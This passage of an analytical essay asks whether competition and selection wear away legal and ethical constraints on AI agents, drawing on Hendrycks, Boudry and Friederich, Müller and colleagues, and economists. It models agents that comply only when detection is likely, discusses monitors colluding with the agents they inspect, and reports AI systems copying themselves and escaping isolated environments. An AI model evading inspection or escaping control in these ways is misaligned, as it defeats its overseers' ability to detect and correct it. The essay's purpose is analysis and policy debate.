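| Only where detection is 1% | 0.3 × (0.02 − 0.005) | +0.45% |

The conditional complier gains 0.45 per cent per generation, minus any fitness it loses by telling the situations apart. If that loss is 0.5 per cent, it does worse than an agent that simply obeys. It also loses everything it gained from the safe opportunities if it mistakes more than about 18 per cent of the riskier ones for safe ones.

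Selection favours a conditional complier, though slowly, if it makes no mistakes and can tell the situations apart without using extra resources. Conditional compliers that start as 1 per cent of the population need about 1,020 generations, or almost 20 years with weekly copying, to become as common as compliant agents. Ordinary violators need 227 generations when there is no enforcement.

Once conditional compliers have taken over, they violate the constraint at 30 per cent of opportunities, but the inspectors detect a violation at only 0.3 per cent of opportunities. If the inspectors assumed they had detected every violation, they would underestimate lawbreaking by a factor of a hundred.

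Harsher punishment of the offending agent would not solve the problem. The largest possible penalty is 1, the loss of all the agent's copies. Where the chance of detection is 1 per cent, even that penalty gives an expected loss of only 0.01, half the gain. The inspectors would do better to spread the same number of checks evenly, which would make the chance of detection 8 per cent everywhere, twice the 4 per cent threshold. The conditional complier would then have no safe opportunities. Making the two kinds of situation look alike would have the same effect, because the agent would have to act on the average chance of detection.

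Enforcement with gaps preserves compliant behaviour under observation, but not the constraint itself. This matters if a government later cuts inspections. Agents that comply only when observed would immediately violate the constraint more often, whereas agents with a built-in constraint would keep to it until selection removed them, which could take hundreds of generations.

Hendrycks acknowledges that human offenders also comply conditionally. Societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating either, because people with such tendencies hide them while punishment is likely. He calls this "smart restraint" and quotes Boehm's remark that the offenders' "poison sacs remain intact". Every society contains people who comply this way, and most societies still function.

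Any difference must therefore be one of degree, and it could make AI agents either harder or easier to keep in check than people. An AI agent might judge the chance of detection more accurately than a person does. Even Volkswagen's software, which had no intelligence, could distinguish a test from ordinary driving. An agent would also have no fear or guilt to hold it back unless its developers had built in something similar. But investigators can put identical copies of an agent in the same situation a thousand times, with and without signs of an inspector, and can try to examine what happens inside the system, neither of which is possible with a human suspect. Nobody knows which advantage will be larger as agents become more capable, and we can't work it out from an argument about selection alone.

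### Whether control selects for evasion

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raise a more general version of this worry in an April 2026 paper about AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of such systems will select most strongly for traits that allow escape. They compare this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics and pests becoming resistant to pesticides.

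Suppose that one bacterium in a population of a million is resistant to an antibiotic that kills 99.9 per cent of the others. About a thousand ordinary bacteria survive, so the resistant one's share rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. A second dose leaves about one of each. A treatment that killed every bacterium would leave nothing to evolve. For this reason the three researchers want people to keep absolute central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

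The comparison with antibiotic resistance is good for limits on copying but weaker for other constraints. A bacterium can't survive an antibiotic by complying with it, and an agent that complies with a limit on copying leaves no extra copies, so any agent that evades the limit has a huge advantage. A rule against fraud is different, because an honest agent can still do business and people can still copy it. In the two-type model, raising the detection rate from 8 to 50 per cent increases the advantage of a violator that is never caught over one that sometimes is from 0.04 to 0.25. Its advantage over a compliant agent stays at 0.02 at most, however strict the enforcement, and any disadvantages of evasion reduce it. Strict enforcement of honesty therefore doesn't favour evasion in the way that an antibiotic favours resistance, as long as honest agents can earn enough to keep operating.

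In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that if AI systems were reproducing without human supervision, attempts to stamp them out would select for the ones that are hardest to remove. He disagrees about the likely result because he expects defenders to adapt too, as defenders have in other contests, with help from well-behaved AI systems. Computer viruses, some of them designed to change their own code, have competed with antivirus software for decades, and neither side has won permanently. Parasites also rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

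The record of computer viruses is reassuring, but people wrote the viruses, and they were about as clever as the defenders. Boudry grants that a system that improved itself fast enough could win before anyone responded, though he finds this very implausible. An endless arms race would always leave some violators, as in the model where enforcement held them at 5 per cent. That might be tolerable when the violation is petty fraud but intolerable when a single agent could cause a disaster.

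Control can also be imperfect because testers see only behaviour. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by what they do, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a failure occurs once in a million tasks, ten thousand tests have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. A million deployed copies that each perform ten tasks a day would then produce about ten such failures daily, even if no agent hid anything.

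### Identity, assets and detectable acts

Punishment generally requires a lasting identity, something to lose, and an act that somebody can detect. A courier firm is fairly easy to punish for speeding because it has a registered name, it has money and vans, and a camera can photograph the vans. AI agents could be harder to punish on each count.

A lasting identity lets a penalty follow the offender. If a caught agent can return under a new name, the penalty shrinks to the fitness the agent loses by changing names. Suppose changing names lowers fitness by 0.01. Violating the constraint raises fitness by 0.02, so an agent gains by violating it even if inspectors detect every case. Deleting the offender doesn't help much if its owner can immediately start an identical copy.

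People who trade with agents could make new identities expensive. They might demand a deposit from every newcomer, or offer only small jobs until the newcomer has a good record. If starting again cost 0.2, a detection rate above 10 per cent would deter violations. But honest newcomers would bear the same cost, which would favour established agents.

Reputation depends on identity in the same way. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview on his podcast, Filan (2025) suggested that reputation might keep trade with AI systems honest even without enforceable contracts. He said that going to court is too expensive for most purchases, and gave the example of his phone, which was stolen in Britain and would cost more to recover than it was worth. Salib, a law professor, agreed that reputation does a lot, but thought it works best in small communities where the same people deal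 with each other repeatedly. Between strangers, he argued, it builds on the law. A company that had no legal right to its bank account and couldn't sue anyone who broke a large contract would not benefit much from a good reputation.

Easy copying could also make reputation stronger. If a thousand agents are exact copies, a fraud by one is evidence about all the others, so customers could treat the lineage as a single trader and refuse to deal with any of them. A human who commits fraud does not face the prospect of a thousand others losing their work because of it. But customers would have to know which lineage an agent belonged to, and every modified copy would make it less clear whether the old record still applied.

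Assets are a more basic problem, because an AI system is itself property. Salib told Filan that if OpenAI's chief executive took the coins from a future model's digital wallet, the law would treat them as the company's coins anyway. A fine on the agent is likewise a fine on its owner. That leaves shutdown as the main threat against the agent itself, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that it would deter very little. The paper considers AI systems at least as capable as people, with goals that differ somewhat from their owners'. A company gets much less value from a system that shares 40 per cent of its goals than from one that shares 80 per cent, so it will want to replace or retrain the first. A legal threat of shutdown adds little for a system that already expects to be shut down.

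If the chance of shutdown is 90 per cent regardless of what the agent does, an offence can raise it by at most 10 percentage points. In the two-type model, that would reduce a penalty of 0.5 to 0.05 and raise the detection rate needed to deter violations from 4 per cent to 40 per cent. This applies to agents that weigh consequences. But punishment can also change a population by removing offenders. A company that stops copying a fraudulent agent has reduced that agent's fitness even if the agent never understood the threat. Shutdown could therefore still select against offenders it fails to deter, provided that it stops the whole lineage.

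Computers can record every step an agent takes, but the volume of records makes violations hard to detect. Suppose a company runs a thousand agents that each take a hundred actions a day. An inspector who can review 200 actions a day will see 0.2 per cent of them, and reaching the 4 per cent threshold would take 20 inspectors who recognised every violation they saw. Other AI systems could do most of the reading, but they would have to be honest too. If they are copies of the agents they inspect, the defender can reasonably worry about collusion.

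A simple answer to all three problems is to punish the owner. Most AI agents work for a person or a company with a name, an address and a bank account. The owner decides which agents spread, and an owner who pays the fines has a reason to copy agents that don't incur them. Legally, the agent is then like one of the courier firm's vans, and the comparison with companies holds.

This answer has two limits. First, a million-dollar fine can't fully deter a company that has only ten thousand dollars, because it can go bankrupt and lose no more than it owns. Second, an AI agent might have no owner to punish, unlike any ordinary company. Salib and Goldstein argue that laws designed to hold people accountable will fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight.

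### Rights, trade and shared law

Salib and Goldstein propose to solve the problem by giving sufficiently capable AI systems something to lose, namely the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue those who wrongfully harm them. Corporations already have these rights, so granting them to non-humans would not be new. Salib and Goldstein regard the rights as a precondition for imposing legal duties directly on AI systems.

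Salib illustrated the role of contracts with a buyer who receives some goods and doesn't pay. Without courts, the buyer gains 5 by keeping both the goods and the money. If the seller can sue, the buyer's gain falls to 2, which is less than he would have made from an honest deal. Both sides can foresee this, so they usually trade honestly and never go to court. In Filan's interview, Salib accepted that AI systems and people couldn't prevent a war just by signing a contract, since there might be no judge left to enforce it. The hope is that ordinary trade will make peace more valuable than war. If trade brings an AI system 1 unit a day and a successful war would bring 100 once, peace is the better choice when the system expects more than 100 days of trade.

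Hendrycks objects that people will have nothing to trade. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage. Suppose an AI agent can do research worth $1,000 in an hour or inspect 20 pipes, while a person can inspect only two. Each pipe the agent inspects costs it $50 of research, so it gains by paying a person less than $50 per pipe. This assumes the agent's time is scarce. If somebody can run another copy for $1 an hour, inspecting a pipe costs five cents, and few people could live on what the agent would then pay them. Cheap copying threatens this reason for restraint more directly than a lack of human talent does, though a shortage of computing power would raise the price of a copy.

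Hendrycks wants the opposite policy, even though Salib and Goldstein are both affiliated with the centre he directs. He advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which systems spread. The two sides worry about different failures. There is little the law can take from agents that own nothing. But agents that can own money can buy computing power and run more copies of themselves, so those that earned the most could spread the most, including any that cheated without being caught.

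Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, offers a reason to expect AI systems to respect people's property even when people have nothing to sell. He argues that someone choosing a country to retire to would ask whether prices were low and whether the law protected them from theft and violence, rather than study surveys of its inhabitants' values. He thinks people should judge future robots the same way. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people, people could live comfortably on the income from their property.

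The LessWrong post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that an AI system that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. That is true, but Hanson's proposal is for cases where nobody knows how to build such a system. A more damaging objection is that the law AI agents use among themselves need not include people. Slave societies enforced contracts and property rights between free people while denying both to the people they enslaved. Such law would protect people only if AI agents could not exclude them without weakening the protection the agents themselves relied on.

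## The view that AI agents are bred by people, not naturally selected

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich doubt that AI agents will undergo the kind of natural selection Hendrycks describes, whereas most of his critics dispute what that selection will do. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and copy, much as dog breeders decide which dogs will have puppies. Breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs, so Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect AI systems to be selfish merely because they compete.

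### Two senses of natural selection

Lewontin's conditions do not specify why some individuals leave more descendants than others. In the wild the reason might be a drought or a predator, and on a farm it is usually the farmer's choice. Dogs, for example, differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone or prevent it from breeding, so all three conditions hold and the population becomes gentler.

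Darwin relied on the overlap between breeding and natural selection in *On the Origin of Species*. He began with methodical selection, in which a breeder deliberately works towards a trait. He then discussed unconscious selection, in which owners change a breed without intending to, by favouring some animals over others, and gradually turned to nature, where nobody is choosing.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of moving between a broad sense of "natural selection" and a narrow one. To show that AI systems will evolve by natural selection, he needs only the broad sense, which includes dog breeding. But when he says that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, his evidence comes from animals that evolved without anyone choosing among them. The generalisation is fair for this blind selection, but he hasn't shown that AI systems will undergo it. Hendrycks explains in an appendix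 that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but it matters a great deal for predicting an animal's temperament.

They also use "selfish" more narrowly than Hendrycks does. For them, an AI agent is selfish to the extent that its own survival is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. An agent that defrauds people only because its owner profits from the fraud is not selfish in this sense, although it is the kind of agent that worries Hendrycks.

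Some writers think it makes no difference that AI systems depend on people. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel argues that the replicators are particular traits and patterns in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A replicator needn't build its own body, since parasites use hosts that a different genome built. Boudry and Friederich could accept all of this. Breeders' taste already explains a cocker spaniel's floppy ears, even if one can also say that the dog's genes trick breeders into copying them by producing such ears. They think the replicator's point of view is useful mainly where nobody is choosing, or where people copy things without much thought, as they do with superstitions and catchy tunes.

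That exception could matter for AI agents. If users keep choosing an assistant because it flatters them, despite its worse advice, flattery spreads and harms users without anyone intending it. This would be closer to Darwin's unconscious selection than to a breeding programme.

### Darwinian spaces

We can use Lewontin's conditions to determine whether a population evolves by natural selection, but not how closely it resembles the standard examples. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a way to grade this resemblance in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He places each population in an abstract "Darwinian space", where each dimension is a respect in which a population can be more or less typical of Darwinian evolution.

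One dimension is how accurately individuals copy themselves. Another is how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning the degree to which small changes in an organism lead to small changes in its fitness. A third is how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck. Populations near one corner of the space are paradigm cases, and the rest are more or less marginal. Most computer viruses are marginal because they spread at different rates but don't mutate. Empires are also marginal, because they grow and shrink without clearly having offspring.

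Boudry and Friederich use this framework, with some dimensions of their own, to argue that AI systems are far from the paradigm.

| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Unclear, but probably designers to a large extent |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | From many systems, including competitors' |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
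| Choice of survivors | Nobody chooses | People choose, with some foresight |

Borrowing between systems mixes their lineages. A feature that made one lineage successful may soon appear in all its rivals, so selection between lineages has less effect. This doesn't clearly help or harm constraints, because a developer can copy a competitor's safety measure as easily as its method of getting round a regulation. Large redesigns are similarly neutral, since a designer can add or delete a constraint in an afternoon.

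The choice of survivors is the dimension that matters most to Boudry and Friederich's argument. Even if every variation were random, people could still determine what kind of system spread by choosing which variants to keep. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Some developers do use genetic algorithms, programs that generate many variants of a solution and keep the best ones, but people still decide whether to launch, change or abandon the result. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* likewise classifies experiments that evolve robots as models of artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems that serve people slightly better to multiply while disobedient ones die out.

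The framework clarifies the disagreement with Hendrycks but doesn't settle it, because it sets no threshold at which a population stops being Darwinian enough to produce selfishness. A population can also be marginal in every respect listed in the table and still lose its constraints, if the people choosing which agents survive don't value those constraints.

### Bred does not mean safe

Boudry and Friederich accept this last point. An army that designed AI systems to kill, and kept improving the deadliest ones, would be breeding them. The systems would be domesticated, in the technical sense that people controlled their reproduction, but still very dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and some breeds, such as the American Bully XL, can threaten even their owners.

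Breeders can also get results they didn't want. Until recently they knew nothing about DNA and judged animals and plants by what they could observe. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous because breeding had reactivated a dormant gene. Developers poorly understand how modern AI systems work inside, so they may be returning to this older kind of engineering. People can select deliberately without understanding the mechanism, but choosing for one trait can then bring along another.

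Boudry and Friederich's reassurance no longer holds if AI systems go feral. A feral animal descends from domesticated ones but reproduces outside human control, and a feral AI system would copy itself without supervision, as a computer virus does. If the copies also varied, blind selection could begin. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that many generations of such competition would probably produce agents that sought dominance and resisted being switched off. They can't rule out that someone will release such a system by accident or set up the competition on purpose.

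They add that even then, very intelligent AI systems might plan their successors, and so breed themselves, rather than leave their evolution to chance. That may be right, but it should not reassure people much, because the systems would choose by their own standards, and nothing in the argument shows that those standards would include obeying human law.

Biologists also disagree about what domestication is. Boudry and Friederich define it by control of reproduction, so they count house cats as only partly domesticated, because most cats choose their own mates. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, point out that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control. They found no existing definition that consistently separates domestic populations from others. The breeding argument can still hold without an agreed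 definition, because it requires only that people's choices largely determine which AI systems spread, but calling those systems "domesticated" doesn't show that they are docile.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The debate resumed in April 2026, when *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, drew a very similar distinction. In a breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment. An early example of the second kind is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and parasites of those parasites evolved there, though nobody had set out to produce them. The programs couldn't leave the computers that ran the simulation.

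The three researchers think some current methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on benchmarks. A better coding agent may also be better at improving coding agents. Boudry replies that people still decide what counts as success, because they chose the benchmarks, which involve fixing software bugs and solving programming exercises. He is right that this is breeding, but people can choose a measure without choosing the behaviour that scores best on it, as happened with the boat-racing agent that went round in circles.

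Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but think regulators couldn't apply it as it stands. They want an assessment of five properties:

- whether a system can start new copies of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
- whether anything rewrites, merges or retrains them;
- what pressures select among the versions;
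- how much access the system has to browsers, cloud computers and other outside resources.

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each lineage, and would forbid agents to buy cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Their list of selection pressures includes market performance and user engagement as well as survival and evasion, so an agent under complete human control could show several of the five properties. That is sensible if the aim is to notice a population drifting out of control before it goes feral.

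### Many breeders with different aims

Müller and his co-authors object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over copying. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, modify it and pass it on. Hobbyists, customers and competitors influence which versions spread, and the three researchers think this resembles ecology more than animal breeding.

Boudry answers that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and most dog breeds through their own choices, without a central programme and often without thinking about the long-term effect. He adds that breeders' varied tastes make it less likely that all lineages will develop the same trait, since people have bred dogs in many different directions.

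This is a good reply to the claim that dispersed control amounts to blind selection. It is less convincing as reassurance, because foresight is a matter of degree in Darwinian spaces. A company that tests a model for months before release chooses with much more foresight than a thousand users who keep whichever version seems to work. Adding careless selectors makes selection in a population blinder, even if it never becomes completely blind.

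The three researchers also object that selection continues after the developer has finished. A company may select for docility, but a platform might then favour versions that hold users' attention or evade filters, and adversaries might favour versions better at attacks. Boudry accepts that this could do serious harm. He compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, where the harm comes from the human pursuit of profit. The researchers ask who was controlling whom as people bred cannabis for a stronger effect, but he sees only a familiar worry about addiction.

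With this answer, Boudry can keep his claim about what causes the harm. But the cause matters less to the question of whether AI agents will keep their constraints. A person who loses her savings to a fraudulent agent loses just as much whether a human criminal or blind selection favoured the fraud.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and his co-authors argue that the comparison with farm animals fails because AI developers are selecting for a different kind of trait. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and these traits didn't help the animals escape. Developers are selecting for cleverness, and cleverer animals are harder to keep in a pen. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research illustrates the contrast with a figure in which selecting AI systems for higher benchmark scores gradually erodes human control.

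The Price equation shows what this objection requires. Let C be an agent's capability and Z the strength of its constraint, both measured in standard deviations. Suppose buyers care only about capability, so that an agent's relative fitness is

W = 1 + b(C − C̄).

The selection term for the constraint is then

Cov(Z, W) = b·Cov(Z, C).

Although nobody is selecting against the constraint, breeding for capability weakens it if more capable agents tend to have weaker constraints. Breeding for capability doesn't affect the constraint if the two traits are uncorrelated. With b = 0.1 and a correlation of −0.2, the average constraint falls by 0.02 standard deviations per generation, or a full standard deviation in 50 generations if the correlation persists and new variation keeps appearing. Developers could prevent this by strengthening the constraint by 0.02 standard deviations in each new version.

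The dispute is therefore about the correlation, and Boudry offers chess programs as evidence that it can be zero. People have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now easily beat the best humans but are no harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance doesn't come with intelligence, and that either programmers would have to build it in or thousands of generations of blind selection would have to produce it.

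Chess is a weak test, however, because a chess program can act only on the board. Getting better at chess gives it no new way to deceive an inspector or copy itself to another computer. An AI agent that can write software and use the internet gains such abilities as it improves, whether or not it wants anything. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues also point to a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. For example, an agent that asks its owner to approve every purchase is slower but easier to control than one that buys things by itself. Buyers who want speed would choose the second agent, and human control would weaken even if no agent wanted dominance.

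### Deception and escape

An AI agent could deceive a breeder who judges it only by its behaviour. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish agent would hide its selfishness if it understood how people were selecting it. They answer that the agent must already be selfish to have a motive to hide it, so using this argument to explain where selfishness comes from is circular. For deception to evolve by selection, agents would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and reversing the change.

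The charge of circularity applies only to deliberate deception. Camouflage evolves in moths, which have no intentions, because birds eat the moths they notice. Testers might similarly remove the violators they notice and leave the others. But removal alone barely increases the share of covert violators. Suppose 2 per cent of a developer's candidate agents break a rule openly and 0.1 per cent break it only where tests don't check. If the developer discards every open violator, the covert ones rise from 0.1 per cent of the candidates to 0.102 per cent of those left. They become common only if they have another advantage over honest agents, perhaps because owners profit from the undetected violations and copy the agents responsible.

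In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says he thinks current language models only appear to deceive, just as a model might profess love in a romantic story, and that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, in which he wrote that deception seems to reduce a model's fitness because laboratories retrain against it. If so, models that deceive without being caught are more likely to spread than those that are caught.

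Müller and his co-authors think the danger of escape is already close. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, exploiting weaknesses in other computers to do so. They accept that evolution didn't produce this ability, but argue that the ability could let uncontrolled evolution begin. A commenter on Boudry's post similarly objected that agents running on OpenAI's models had recently broken out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is strong evidence that developers can lose control of what agents do. By Boudry's criterion, though, an agent remains domesticated as long as people decide which versions to copy, just as a dog that escapes and bites a neighbour is still domesticated.

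In their reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against possible serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle does not account for the benefits people lose by avoiding a technology, and he blames it for air pollution deaths that nuclear power could have prevented. He accepts that truly catastrophic risks may deserve special caution, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. They therefore disagree less about what to do than about how soon feral AI could appear.

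### When the breeders compete

AI agents can lose a costly constraint even while people choose which agents to keep. In Hendrycks's own example, a company picks the agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" because that agent makes more money. This is breeding, since the company knows what it wants and selects for it.

Even if people deliberately choose every AI agent, nobody chooses which companies grow, and the agents used by faster-growing companies become more common. The comparison with dogs misses this because dog owners seldom depend on their dogs to stay in business. Suppose 90 per cent of companies want law-abiding agents and 10 per cent want agents that cheat when it seems safe. If no company ever changes its mind and all grow at the same rate, cheating agents remain at 10 per cent, however often people replace them. This is the variety that Boudry expects from having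 many breeders. If companies with cheating agents instead grow 2 per cent faster in each round, the ratio of honest companies to dishonest ones starts at 9 to 1 and shrinks by a factor of 1.02 per round. The two groups are equal in size after ln 9 / ln 1.02, or about 111 rounds.

Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can have results no company intended, but they argue that consumers' preferences, regulation and liability are also selection pressures, and that these made flying and nuclear power safer. They conclude that selfish AI systems would probably have no advantage under such pressures. This is reasonable for their narrow sense of selfishness, since customers have no use for an agent that puts its own survival above its work. The conclusion doesn't extend to an obedient agent that defrauds strangers on its owner's behalf.

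The policy analyst Will Rinehart has argued, as Boudry reports it, that competition is pushing companies towards better alignment, meaning closer agreement between what AI systems do and what people want. Models have scored better on alignment tests over time, and the pressure to release new ones has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Boudry sees this as domestication working as it should.

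If the scores reflect how models behave in use, they count against the idea that competition generally erodes constraints. They also make commercial sense, because a company can't easily sell an agent that ignores its instructions. But an agent that practised conditional compliance could earn the same scores. Doing what the customer wants is also different from obeying the law. If a customer asked for help hiding income from the tax office, a better-aligned agent might refuse, or it might do the job more competently. Rinehart's claim is therefore most convincing for constraints that protect the buyer. Evidence about other constraints would have to come from cases in which breaking a rule benefits the buyer and harms somebody else.

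### Dogs, companies and the parity objection

The breeding argument supports the parity objection in one respect, since dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions without becoming more and more selfish. The two senses of "natural selection" help explain how Hendrycks's argument goes wrong. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a version of Boudry's essay from May 2026, states the shared conclusion: "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction."

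In another respect, the two objections conflict. The parity objection compares AI agents with companies, states and cells, which nobody breeds. If AI agents resemble dogs because people choose which ones to copy, the survival of constraints among those other competitors is weaker direct evidence about AI agents. It is still indirectly relevant, because the agents' owners are under constraints too. A company that risks fines and lost customers when its agent breaks the law has reason to breed a law-abiding agent, so the agent's constraints depend on how well the company keeps its own.

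Boudry and Friederich concede that blind selection would probably make AI agents selfish, and they rely on people to prevent such selection. A defender of the parity objection need not concede this, because animal bodies evolved ways to restrain their cells without any breeder. If AI agents escaped human control, the breeding argument would no longer reassure us, but the parity objection would still leave open whether something else could restrain them as bodies restrain cells.

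## Why companies keep some costly constraints and drop others

If AI agents will be about as law-abiding as their owners want them to be, it matters why companies obey laws. Selection among companies may be too weak to remove a constraint that costs them a little, the law may make violations unprofitable, or customers may reward compliance enough to cover its cost. If weak selection is responsible, the constraint should erode when competition becomes fiercer. If the law is responsible, the constraint should erode when inspections stop. If customers are responsible, it should survive without inspections, but only where the people it protects can take their business elsewhere.

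### Markets as natural selection

Economists argued about selection among companies long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Their textbooks assumed that companies maximise profit, and critics objected that managers rarely know enough to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, answered that a market can favour profitable behaviour even if no manager aims for it. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, different travellers keep going, although nobody has changed course.

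Laws and customers help determine which companies survive. A heavy fine for dumping waste shifts the advantage from companies that dump their waste to companies that treat it. Alchian's reasoning therefore doesn't imply that lawbreakers will do better in general.

In Armen Alchian's evolutionary account of companies, imitation takes the place of heredity, innovation the place of mutation, and positive profits the place of natural selection. To survive, a company has to do well enough against its actual competitors to avoid losses, but it doesn't need the largest possible profit. Suppose a constraint costs an otherwise typical company 2 per cent of its revenue. If companies in its industry usually keep 8 per cent of revenue as profit, this one keeps 6 per cent and survives. If competition has reduced the usual margin to 1 per cent, it loses money.

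Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, arguing that economists may treat companies as if they maximised their returns, because a company that behaved very differently would probably not stay in business for long. His argument implies that companies can rarely keep a constraint that is a net disadvantage, whereas Alchian's implies that a company can keep one as long as it still makes a profit.

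The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian hadn't explained how companies maintain successful behaviour and copy it from each other. If a company profits by accident, its rivals can't easily learn what to imitate. The problem is worse for hidden violations, because hiding them from inspectors also hides them from rivals, which slows their spread. If a company grows by secretly evading tax, for example, rivals who see the growth may copy its advertising instead.

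Long survival is also poor evidence that a constraint helps a company, because a company can survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years, the heirs of about a dozen pairs would be. So a critic who points to a century-old company that never cheated hasn't yet shown that honesty helped it.

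### How strong selection among companies is

*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reviews evidence that factories making the same product differ widely in productivity, which they would not if markets quickly removed inefficient producers. Within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the average ratio is more than five to one. The better American plant could give up 2 per cent of its output to obey a rule and still make 1.88 times as much as the worse one.

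A small handicap could still matter in the long run. More productive businesses are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have studied. But a plant that is 10 per cent more productive than average one year tends to be only 6 to 8 per cent above average the next, and at that rate its advantage would shrink to between 1 and 3 per cent after five years. A rule that costs 2 per cent every year is a lasting handicap, so over decades it may matter more than a snapshot of the industry suggests.

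Companies also copy practices imprecisely, both from each other and between their own plants. In a survey of 32,000 American manufacturing plants, Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives Differences in Management?*, found that 40 per cent of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm.

Outright failure removes few large companies. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half of them disappeared within ten years of entering the database, and a company's chance of disappearing in a given year hardly depended on its age. But 45.1 per cent of the disappearances were mergers or acquisitions, while 4.5 per cent were bankruptcies and 3.5 per cent were liquidations. If half of companies disappear within ten years, about 6.7 per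 cent disappear each year, so bankruptcy and liquidation together removed about one company in 190 a year.

At that rate, failure alone would spread cheating very slowly. Suppose 1 per cent of companies cheat, cheats never fail, honest companies fail at the rate just given, and new companies cheat in the same proportion as existing ones. Cheats would then take about 850 years to make up half of all companies. The database lists the reason for another 43 per cent of exits as "other" or "unlisted", and some of these may be failures. If all of them were, the time would fall to about 130 years.

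Practices can spread much faster when companies change their own behaviour. Syverson describes a study of US iron ore mines, which high transport costs had long protected from foreign competitors. The mines' labour contracts strictly limited which workers could do which tasks. For several decades before 1980, the mines produced about two tons of ore per worker-hour. Brazilian ore then became cheap enough to compete around the Great Lakes, and the mines negotiated looser rules and shed workers. By 1985 they produced four tons per worker-hour. Nearly all of the improvement came from existing mines changing how they worked, rather than from other mines replacing them.

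Those mines had hardly faced any competition by 1975, so an economist who visited them that year could easily have concluded, wrongly, that strict work rules survive it. Distance also limits competition in the concrete industry, because concrete is expensive to transport and plants compete mainly with their neighbours. Syverson found that in areas with more construction, where plants are closer together, the least productive plants are better than the least productive plants elsewhere, and the gaps between plants are smaller. Weak selection therefore explains why some costly constraints survive, but it occurs only in particular markets, and a constraint that depends on it can disappear within a few years after a new competitor arrives.

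### What competition does to misconduct

Companies can legally drop work rules, but other constraints have the support of law or morality. Shleifer (2004) considers these in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* and argues that competition spreads behaviour that people often blame on greed. His examples are child labour, corruption, high executive pay, manipulated company earnings and the commercial activities of universities. He assumes that owners value ethical behaviour but, as with most goods, choose less of it when their income falls.

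Suppose a workshop sells 10,000 pairs of shoes a year at $20 a pair. Each pair costs $18 to make with adult workers and would cost $16 with children. The owner refuses to hire children and earns $20,000 instead of $40,000, so he gives up half of what he could earn. When rivals hire children, the price falls to $18.50. He now earns $5,000 and could earn $25,000, so he gives up four-fifths of what he could earn. If the price falls below $18, he has to hire children or close, even though he is no greedier than before.

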